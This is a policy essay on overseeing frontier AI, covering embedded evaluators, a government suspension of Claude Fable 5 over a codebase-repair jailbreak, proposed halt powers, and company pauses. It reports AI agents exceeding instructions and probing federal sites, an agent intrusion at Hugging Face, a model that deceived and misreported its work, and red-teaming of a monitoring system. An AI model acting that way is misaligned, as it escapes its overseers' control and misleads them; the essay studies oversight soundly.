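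Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could speed up other AI developers. That concern is fair, and people worried about the pace of AI should share it. Secrets can also leak from outside evaluators. METR had two security incidents earlier in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. But a developer can keep information from competitors and still share it with a regulator. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis of an OpenAI proposal, Khan (2026) suggests that developers file a confidential, unredacted version with the regulator and that someone other than the developer settle disputes over redactions. Either change would improve on Anthropic's arrangement, in which the company makes the final decision about its own secrets.

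The redactions may matter less than a check that METR never finished. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and improving capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic may have had a good reason. Still, an audit differs from a company's own report because the auditor chooses what to examine, and a company that can remove a question takes back some of that choice.

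### Dependence on the client

METR takes no payment from Anthropic for this work, although it receives free use of the models. Anthropic says that its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR depends on frontier companies mainly for access, without which it would have little to evaluate. It has acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

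Gyges (2026) gives the most hostile assessment, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the people it evaluates, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic had discussed a job there and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

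Evaluators who work in a company's office could grow even closer to its staff. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called embedding evaluators "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" when Krywko interviewed her for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, made a similar point about auditors who go to staff drinks on Fridays. But he also insists that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. An evaluator who talks to engineers every day would get that access, but would probably also grow close to them.

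Gyges is right about authority, but METR has been more willing to criticise Anthropic than a captured evaluator would be. METR (2026) reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It found that a staff survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. In November METR said publicly that Anthropic had withheld most of the best evidence. Both criticisms could have made the next visit harder to arrange.

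Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would hire the verifiers that judge them. The Transparency Coalition, which supports third-party audits, cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which signed off on Enron's books and collapsed, to show what auditors stand to lose. The example is odd, because the risk to its reputation didn't stop Andersen from signing. Licensing gives the government some control over bad verifiers, but developers would still prefer lenient ones. Some clients have paid for serious scrutiny, as Huawei did with the evaluation centre that examined its telecom equipment in Britain. But a developer that can choose among competing verifiers has more influence than one that must accept an assigned inspector.

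### Auditing without an agreed standard

Frontier AI has little comparable to the accounting rules that financial auditors apply. The Transparency Coalition describes the US government's 2023 risk management framework as the only generally recognised framework of its kind, and it is voluntary. A compliance auditor therefore has to rely largely on the safety framework that the developer wrote. The auditor can usefully find that a company broke its promises, but a company with undemanding promises will pass.

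In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that the science does not yet support the verification and auditing that people are discussing. Companies do not usually make standardised safety claims that an outsider could check, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment benchmarks may show only that a model has learned in training to do well on them. Models' behaviour and visible reasoning are also becoming less reliable as evidence.

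This weakens the case for audits as a replacement for judgement. METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and still could only estimate a speed-up between 1.3 and 3. If a law required a halt at a speed-up of two, they could not have said with any confidence whether Anthropic had reached it. Evaluators should still be sent in, because outsiders need access to develop better measures. But an official who waits for an auditor to establish danger beyond doubt may wait indefinitely.

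### Too few evaluators, and deadlines that pass without them

Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. No outside group comes close to that at a frontier company. Developers also want to hire the people who could do these audits, as the job offer to METR's team member illustrates.

METR's recent output suggests how much a well-funded group can manage. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Between the start of September and 5 November, it published evaluations of two Claude models, reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, and the acceleration assessment, all of which concerned Anthropic. It also published a test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, carried out by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research. Six companies now have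 until the end of December to find auditors. If each wanted a team the size of METR's at Anthropic, they would need 36 people in total.

The reviews also take time. METR judged that, as of 15 July, Anthropic's models might have crossed the early warning threshold, but it did not publish this judgement until 5 November, almost four months later. By then it had evaluated two newer Claude models. Anthropic may have heard METR's concerns earlier in private, but outsiders who might have pressed the company to slow down had to wait for publication.

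When a review runs late, a law can either make the developer wait, which amounts to pre-approval, or let the release proceed. OpenAI chose the second option in its June 2026 blueprint for federal law. Under its plan, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could not block them, and a developer could release a model if the centre missed its deadline. Khan points out that such a requirement is only as binding as the centre's capacity allows. An understaffed agency would not delay any releases, and a developer would have little reason to help it work faster.

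OpenAI's deadline is sensible in that, without one, an agency could delay a harmless model for months because it hadn't hired staff. But if the model is released when the deadline passes, the public bears the risk of a slow agency. Khan's other suggestion, a government team, might ease the problem. With only about five frontier developers to assess, it could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from scratch.

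### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Both work alongside the staff they watch and see problems before they appear in a published report. But bank supervisors work for the government. A bank cannot send them away, drop a question they want to ask or decide which findings to redact, and their agency can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice. American law also bars senior examiners, for a year after they leave the agency, from taking a job at a bank they supervised. METR has none of these powers or protections at Anthropic, but it can publish its findings, while bank examiners' reports are normally confidential.

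Even supervisors with real authority do not always use it. Before Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had identified weaknesses there, but the Fed's own review concluded that they had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly. Evaluators without authority can still be useful. The METR and Redwood employees spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI was not required to fix them but says it has patched those that affected the live system. METR has not verified the patches.

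Repairs of this kind require little sacrifice from a company, so they are weaker evidence of what would happen if an evaluator recommended abandoning a training run. Amodei seems to accept that voluntary access is not enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes outside testing, auditing and embedded evaluators among its principles for legislation, alongside a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Anthropic also aims to propose by 15 December how governments could help to fund embedded evaluators, secure their access and protect their independence. Such a law could stop a company from sending evaluators away after a bad review, but the company could still continue its work unless someone had the authority to stop it.

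## Who can order a halt, and how it was done in 2026

The US government held back frontier AI models twice in June 2026. It ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two models, and it asked OpenAI to delay the release of another. No AI statute gave it the power to do either, and nobody had settled beforehand what evidence it needed or how the companies could get the restrictions lifted.

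A well-drafted stop power specifies in advance which official can order a halt and what evidence that official needs. It also specifies whether the order can cover training and internal use as well as release, how long it lasts, who can overturn it, and what the company must do before it restarts.

Someone with the power to order a halt still has to use it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident in February 2026 at a transit station near Boston, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes, riders walked past a marked stop button that any of them could have pressed. He died ten days later. An official who has to stop an AI model faces a less visible danger, and the controls are inside a company the official doesn't run.

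### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. It offered the same model with some safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers through a programme run with the government.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an export-control directive suspending access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic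 could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Axios reported that the company had 90 minutes to do so.

The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a jailbreak that got around Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work.

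Anthropic complied but objected to both the evidence and the procedure. It argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. Anthropic had aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very hard to find, and to catch misuse by monitoring. The government had helped test the safeguards in the weeks before the launch, alongside Britain's AI Security Institute and private groups. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

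Nearly everything the public knows about the reason for the directive comes from Anthropic, which received it. The government has not published the directive or stated its legal basis, and officials may have had evidence that they did not share. They also had some grounds for caution. Anthropic itself had judged the model too risky to release without filters, so a flaw in those filters mattered more than it would have in an ordinary chatbot. Other models could find the same few bugs, but a determined user might have obtained more than that by bypassing the filters. Without a published finding, outsiders cannot tell whether the government acted on serious secret evidence or overreacted to a small flaw.

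Access to the models returned in stages. By 26 June the government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated jailbreak, regained access on 30 June and redeployed Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the letter. Perez points out that laws on stopping AI almost entirely neglect this kind of structured reopening, in which each step depends on evidence.

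### The request to OpenAI

In late June the administration asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 over cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI complied under protest and had released the model by 9 July. Perez attributes the government's leverage to voluntary agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 with what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By May 2026 Microsoft, Google and xAI had made similar agreements, which give the government early access to models for review.

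OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but it probably expected that refusing would bring an order, since the Commerce Department had taken a competitor's best models offline two weeks earlier. A voluntary system can work quite well when companies have just seen the government force a halt. It may work less well a year later, or under an administration that companies do not expect to act.

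The government's request covered only the public release. During those same weeks, OpenAI was running the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, mostly with an unreleased research model that a release delay could not have affected. The government had asked the right company to be careful about the right kind of danger, but its request did not cover the more dangerous activity.

### What monitoring contributed, and why officials used other laws

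Monitoring gave the government early access to both companies' models, but it did not lead to the decision to stop Fable. The government took part in weeks of testing before the launch, and the release went ahead. As far as outsiders know, the government changed its mind because somebody shared a jailbreak with it. California's SB 53 does not count the discovery of a jailbreak as a critical safety incident, so the state's reporting system would not have caught it either.

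Testing was more useful for the restart. Officials were worried about a specific bypass, so Anthropic could build a filter against it and both sides could check whether the filter worked. A vaguer fear about the model's abilities would have been much harder to resolve in 19 days.

Neither stop was based on an AI statute because no suitable one existed. Congress had not passed one, and the state laws require reporting and disclosure. A week before the directive, President Trump signed Executive Order 14,409, which recognises the risks of frontier models but does not specify who may halt one. Its section on frontier models states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

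Officials therefore used export controls, which were a poor fit. Export controls restrict which people and countries may receive a technology, but the worry about Fable was what any user might do with it. The directive affected American customers only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from other users. If it could have, American hackers could have kept using the jailbreak. The directive also left the company free to keep training the model and to let its American staff use it.

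In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and says developers need to evaluate whether they need internal controls to check users' nationality. A company with such controls could obey an identical directive next time while keeping its model online across the United States.

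### A federal power written for AI

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill on frontier AI, contains the most detailed power to halt AI before Congress. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but would not need their agreement.

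An order could apply only to certain users, certain purposes, or any use without a specified safeguard. In June, such a power would have let the government suspend Fable's use for cybersecurity work while leaving its other uses available. An order would also cover modified versions of the model, so a company could not avoid it by fine-tuning the model and renaming it. Unless the order exempted them, it would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the model's outputs.

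The process has two stages:

- **Provisional order.** The Secretary can issue this on a preliminary determination, before making a full finding. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The order takes effect when the company receives it and lapses after 45 days at most. The company has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request.
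- **Final order.** This requires a written finding that sets out the facts. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time.

Anyone who violates an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. These penalties would matter even to a company spending billions on training.

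The bill's trigger is looser than it sounds, because it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Its definition of catastrophic risk, like SB 53's, covers any foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or extreme damage. Read literally, only the risk has to be present, and the deaths could be years away. A Secretary who wanted to act early could rely on that reading, but the company's lawyers would argue that "imminent" must mean the harm is close. The Secretary would have struggled to use the power on 5 July, when OpenAI's agents controlled one internal server and had hurt nobody.

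The bill protects companies better from a long halt than from a short one. Except on constitutional grounds, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. A Secretary who suspended a model for 45 days and then let the order lapse would probably never have to defend it in court. The hearing would offer some protection because the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence, but the Secretary could choose the hearing officer. The bill forbids a second provisional order on the same facts, but 45 days is already more than twice as long as Fable 5 was offline.

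Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue to block such an order made any other way. This looks like an attempt to prevent another directive like June's, but it might not work. The June letter cited national security and named no catastrophic risk, so the government could argue that a similar letter fell outside the clause. Officials would then have an incentive to say as little as possible about their reasons.

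The bill is weakest on carrying out the order. It doesn't explicitly require developers to maintain the ability to shut a model down, and it has no procedure for checking that they do. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress on the same day, has both the requirement and a procedure for checking it, but it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security act only after an incident and would not let the Secretary stop training. Its list of incidents includes loss of control and a model hiding its actions from monitors, but excludes events in structured testing. OpenAI could have argued that this exclusion covered the Hugging Face intrusion.

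### Whether a court should decide first

The FRONTIER Act lets an official order a halt months before a court reviews it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would involve a judge within days. A senior official could halt development, internal use or release immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The order would also lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period.

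ARI hopes officials would rarely need the power, because developers would have to write stopping conditions into their own safety frameworks, which would have to meet federal standards. If a developer and the government disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would halt further development or deployment until they settled it. This default could matter more than the emergency power, since most disputes about AI safety are over inconclusive evidence.

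Anthropic's published proposals are more cautious about giving officials discretion. Its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) lists several options for blocking or deterring unsafe models but does not choose among them. An agency could fine a developer, forbid it to release further models until it corrected a violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. One possible safeguard would require the agency to sue for these remedies, with temporary measures allowed when a catastrophe was imminent. Another would let the agency act only on listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk. Such violations would include a missing report or a finding of significant catastrophic risk in the developer's risk assessment or an independent evaluation.

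Under that last option, a halt would depend on findings from monitoring, so it could not come before them. METR took almost four months to publish its judgement that Anthropic's models might have crossed an early warning threshold. If an agency had to wait for such a review, the company might already have replaced the model.

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That is hard to reconcile with *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which Amodei had called in June for regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block or reverse a release that failed to meet high safety standards. The aviation agency grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 by its own emergency order, without going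 to court first.

The ARI design seems a better compromise than having a judge decide whether to allow a first order, because the halt begins at once and the government has three days to bring its evidence. A judge ruling beforehand would have to assess technical evidence from scratch while the model kept running. There is still a good argument for involving a judge early, because a stop power lets a political appointee cripple one company while its competitors carry on. Amodei asked for protection against political favouritism for that reason, and ARI, which supports strong regulation, complains that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

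Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can already require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover on companies that refuse. The power applies to models on the EU market, so it would probably not reach a research model that a company keeps on its own servers in California.

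| Law or proposal | Who orders | Evidence needed | What it can stop | How long | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary view is enough for the first order | Training, release, internal use | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | Commerce hearing; a court after a final order |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident that has already happened | Release and possibly internal use | No stated limit | The Secretary, within five days of an appeal |
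| EU AI Act (in force) | European Commission | A need to act, usually shown by an evaluation | Availability on the EU market | No fixed limit | EU courts |
| ARI blueprint | Named senior federal officials | Substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm | Training, release, internal use | 72 hours unless the government goes to court | A court, on a fast schedule |
| Anthropic's June framework (options) | An agency, perhaps only through a court | A listed violation | Release; in extreme cases, models already in use | Until the developer corrects the violation | A court, on a fast schedule |

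### California's second attempt

California has moved back towards a power to order a halt since Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. On 18 September 2026 he signed an order on outside oversight that also aims to "advance the creation of an AI kill switch" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight*, 2026). On 7 December state lawmakers introduced a package of bills that includes emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026).

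Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the ASSURE Act, or AB 1, the same day. It would let the Office of Emergency Services, which already receives incident reports under SB 53, issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or make a company disclose information about one. AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in an emergency, state officials could stop a company from training a model.

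The bill would give the office better information to act on. It would widen the definition of an incident to include the losses of control that companies disclosed in the summer (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). Developers would have to report incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The state would also assign embedded evaluators to large developers, which could not choose their own.

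An official could use this power earlier than the one in the FRONTIER Act, because it depends on an incident and not on a prediction of mass casualties. It would also place greater demands on an office that mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. The state's evaluators could supply some of the technical judgement the office lacks, if California can hire enough of them.

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, California might keep its power to stop a training run but lose the information it needs to judge reliably when to use it. The bill's preemption clause would probably block the faster reports and the embedded evaluators, but it does not clearly cover emergency orders to halt a model. The clause making section 8 the exclusive route applies only to federal officials.

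### How often anyone stops an AI system

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, tried to measure how often people stop AI systems that cause harm. The study began with about 1,400 real incidents, and two language models from different companies independently coded each one using rules fixed in advance. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents in the final analysis, nobody stopped the system.

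Perez also examined the cases where a stop had been possible but had not happened. Cases of informational, economic and societal harm mostly lacked a legal or institutional requirement for a stop, such as an official with authority to act. Cases involving physical harm or agents mostly lacked the technical ability to stop the system. The technical gap is an argument for requiring developers to build and maintain shutdown systems, as SB 1047 would have done and the FRONTIER Act does not, because legal authority alone can't stop agents that have copied themselves to servers nobody is watching.

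Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven had binding requirements for stopping AI systems. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system could run again. Perez proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every site where someone could halt it. The proposal would also give officials emergency authority over the infrastructure that AI runs on, and give regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence.

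The 80% figure is limited evidence about frontier development because the study covers systems already in use, whereas the most contested stop powers would apply to training runs and models inside a company. The sample also leaves out many successful stops, because a system that is shut down before it hurts anyone rarely produces a recorded incident. Using two language models reduces the effect of one model's quirks, but models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. The survey of laws is stronger evidence because anyone can check whether a statute contains a duty to stop.

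### When a stop is the mistake

The US government's 2010 moratorium on deepwater drilling shows how a halt can go wrong even when the danger is real. On 20 April, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers. On 28 May, with oil still pouring from the well, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended deepwater drilling for six months, halting work on 33 exploratory wells.

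Companies that served the rigs sued. On 22 June a federal judge in New Orleans blocked the moratorium, finding that the department had not shown why one rig's failure justified stopping every rig. The department's report had also given the impression that outside engineers endorsed the moratorium, when they had reviewed only the report's safety recommendations, and several of them objected publicly.

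Salazar issued a second moratorium in July with a fuller explanation, then lifted it on 12 October, seven weeks early. The federal government estimated that the Gulf coast temporarily lost between 8,000 and 12,000 jobs as a result. But the judge had ruled only on the department's reasoning and had not found the other rigs safe. BP did not stop the flow of oil until mid-July, and a second blowout before then would have been very hard to contain. The moratorium may well have been a reasonable precaution that officials justified badly.

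Salazar published a report, so the engineers and the judge could find its faults. Outsiders could not check the June directive in the same way. The drilling companies also got a ruling within 25 days, whereas the FRONTIER Act would keep a developer out of court, except on a constitutional claim, for as long as a provisional order lasted. Emergencies sometimes justify such a delay, but a government that never has to show its evidence will make more mistakes, and each mistake will make the next order harder to defend.

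A mistaken stop can also make people less safe. The June directive took Mythos 5 away from cyber-defenders who were using it to find flaws before criminals did. If the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic said, the directive removed some protection to prevent very little harm.

Drilling in the Gulf was slow to restart after the moratorium ended. Companies still had to meet new safety rules and show that they could contain a blowout before they could drill, and regulators did not approve the first new well of the suspended type until the end of February 2011.

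The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would require every halt order to state the criteria for lifting it. The Secretary would have to answer a request to lift the order within 14 days, and the company could restart after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. This is fair to a company when the danger is a known jailbreak that a new filter can block. It is riskier when a model has deceived the people monitoring it, because researchers have no reliable test to show that it has stopped. Neither the Secretary nor the company might be able to prove whether the danger remained, and the bill would then let the model go back into use.

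## Whether information alone can make a company stop

In 2026, AI companies halted their own work more often than the US government forced them to. Without an order from any official, OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models in July and again in September, and shelved a new model days later. Anthropic delayed training its next model in November, also without an official order.

The case for monitoring without the power to halt depends on disclosure making companies more likely to stop. Once outsiders learn of a danger, the state could fine a company that broke its promises, victims could sue, and insurers could refuse cover. Customers, investors and employees could leave, and legislators could threaten a stricter law.

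### The price of carrying on

A company that cares only about money stops when it expects to lose more by carrying on than it expects to gain:

p × F + L > G

F is the fine, p is the probability that the company has to pay it, L is everything else the company expects to lose, and G is the gain from carrying on. Monitoring can raise p and L, because regulators and customers can't punish what they don't know about. Harm to the public counts toward the company's losses only if somebody can make the company pay for it.

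Under California's SB 53, the fine is at most $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. It applies when a large developer fails to publish or report what the law requires, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own safety framework. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. That is an average of about $137 million a day each, and a company earning that much would cover the maximum fine in less than eleven minutes. The maximum for a hundred violations, $100 million, would still be less than a day's revenue.

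The FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty of $10 million a day is about 7% of the same daily revenue. It would apply only to a company that disobeyed an order to halt, so it would give a company no reason to stop before receiving one.

Revenue is only a rough guide to G. A company that withdraws a model loses sales but saves the cost of running it. A company that halts training keeps selling its existing models, so its revenue may not fall for months. It loses revenue later, when its next model arrives late and competitors have taken some of its customers.

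If a company's next model would add $10 billion a year in profit, a six-week delay would cost it about $1.15 billion, not counting customers lost to competitors. Defying a FRONTIER Act order for the same 42 days would cost at most $420 million in fines. A company that cared only about money might defy the order and pay, so the bill's prison terms for wilful violations probably matter more than its fines. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover, would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue. In this example, that fine would outweigh the profit from not pausing only if the company thought it had at least a 77% chance of paying the full amount.

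### Lawsuits and insurers

Damages in a lawsuit can be much larger than these fines because they grow with the harm. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that voluntary AI standards carry some legal force in the United States, because courts ask whether a company took reasonable precautions and not only whether it took the usual ones. They cite a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat for having no working radio receiver. Few tugboats carried one, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo the tug lost. By the same reasoning, if one AI company publicly delays training to improve its security, a plaintiff could use the delay as evidence against a competitor that kept training without improving its own.

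Liability is weakest against the worst dangers. A plaintiff has to show an injury and trace it to the company, which may be impossible until the damage is done. A company also can't pay out more than it has, so it stands to lose no more from a $10 trillion disaster than from one just large enough to bankrupt it. A 1957 American law formally sets a similar limit for nuclear operators, capping what they owe for an accident at the insurance available to the industry, but as Kierans and colleagues point out, the cap doesn't limit the damage an accident can do.

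Disclosure could make companies look less carefully for danger. Records showing that a company knew of a hazard help plaintiffs, so a cautious lawyer may advise engineers to write less down. Kierans and colleagues think good records can instead help the company. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough records of safety decisions can reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to get. An insurer that refused to cover a dangerous training run could give the developer a strong reason to stop, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to carry insurance, and insurers have no history of AI catastrophes on which to base their prices.

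Amodei wants to keep liability but doesn't think it can ensure safety by itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Anthropic, agrees. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he calls liability vital but says that "the incentives do not line up". California's lawsuit against OpenAI will test how much pressure a court case can apply, though the state filed it four months after the Hugging Face intrusion.

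### Evidence from tap water and factories

The best evidence that disclosure changes conduct comes from environmental law. In 1996 Congress required American water suppliers to report contaminants and violations to their customers every year. Larger utilities had to mail the report to every customer, while smaller ones could publicise it less directly. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008) compared how violations changed at utilities that had to mail reports and at those that didn't, using data on 517 Massachusetts water systems from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that the mailing rule cut total violations by 30% to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

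These are large effects for a letter, especially because most households can't switch to another water supplier. Complaints and local politics probably did more than lost sales.

Investors seem to have mattered more with the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of the chemicals that American factories release each year. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that companies in the register lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the government first published it in 1989. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

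Reported releases fell by nearly half over the following decade, but disclosure can't explain the whole drop, because Congress also tightened air pollution law in 1990. Actual releases may also have fallen less than reported. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton (2006) compared factories' reports with readings from government air monitors, which did not always show the large drops that factories had reported.

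Frontier AI lacks most of what made these rules work. Water violations and chemical releases recur, so a company that ignores one bad report will face another next year, but an AI catastrophe might happen only once. Chemists can measure lead in water, while researchers have no agreed unit for the risk of losing control of a model. The source of a factory's emissions is also known, whereas OpenAI needed a week after the Hugging Face intrusion ended to work out that its own agents were responsible.

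The Massachusetts reports also went to people who could complain about what they read. California keeps its AI incident reports confidential, so customers and investors can't use them to decide which company to avoid.

Mandatory limits also backed both rules. Water utilities already had to meet legal standards, and customers learned from a bad report that their supplier had broken the law. The studies therefore can't show what disclosure would achieve without such standards. They also measured improvements at utilities and factories that stayed open, which is a reason to expect AI disclosure to improve companies' filters, logs and security, but little reason to expect it to make a company abandon a valuable training run.

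Developers could make some AI risks as easy to compare as water pollution. If every company used the same definition and tests to report how often its agents exceeded their instructions, investors could compare companies from year to year. OpenAI took a step in this direction in September when it introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing unexpected behaviour. Without common rules, though, the company that looks hardest for problems will report the most and appear the most dangerous.

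### OpenAI's September pause

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. Hours later it paused training of its latest models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). In one incident, agents found developer keys for Department of Education data but gathered only public information. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online.

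Transluce, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, may have contributed to the pause. It separately reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed that detail and did not cite Transluce's work as a reason for the pause.

OpenAI alone decided to stop, and it would also decide when to restart. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", but did not say what those safeguards were or who would check them. The French site Le Recul noted in *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026) that the company gave no restart date and four days later released a new model it rated as critical for cybersecurity. The pause covered training and some internal work, so it did not prevent the release of a finished model.

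Still, this is good evidence for people who trust companies to respond to information. Nobody was hurt and the agents exposed no private data, so the incidents were far below the level of harm at which SB 53 normally requires a report, but OpenAI stopped anyway. Fear of a federal crackdown doesn't explain the decision very well, since President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". But lawmakers were pressing for stricter rules, and California was already investigating the company.

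### The model OpenAI shelved

Three days later, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal had broken the story earlier that day. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

OpenAI based the decision on its own tests. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other of whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). Jain said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond its task without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's own researchers had raised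 the concerns, so employees seem to have been more important here than any outsider.

Beaumont calls the decision a delay, while Ray calls it a cancellation. The difference was small for customers, because OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. None of these accounts mentions an outside evaluator. OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, seven weeks after it shelved the model. The assessors came from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

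This case had some of the conditions that made water reports effective. OpenAI could compare the model with its predecessor, and a bad score clearly belonged to one model. Holding the model back was also relatively cheap, because the company could still sell the predecessor. An agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did would have harmed customers directly, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to fix the flaw. That reason would be weaker if a model served its users well but was dangerous to everyone else.

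### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety. Some headlines wrongly described it as a pause on the model's release.

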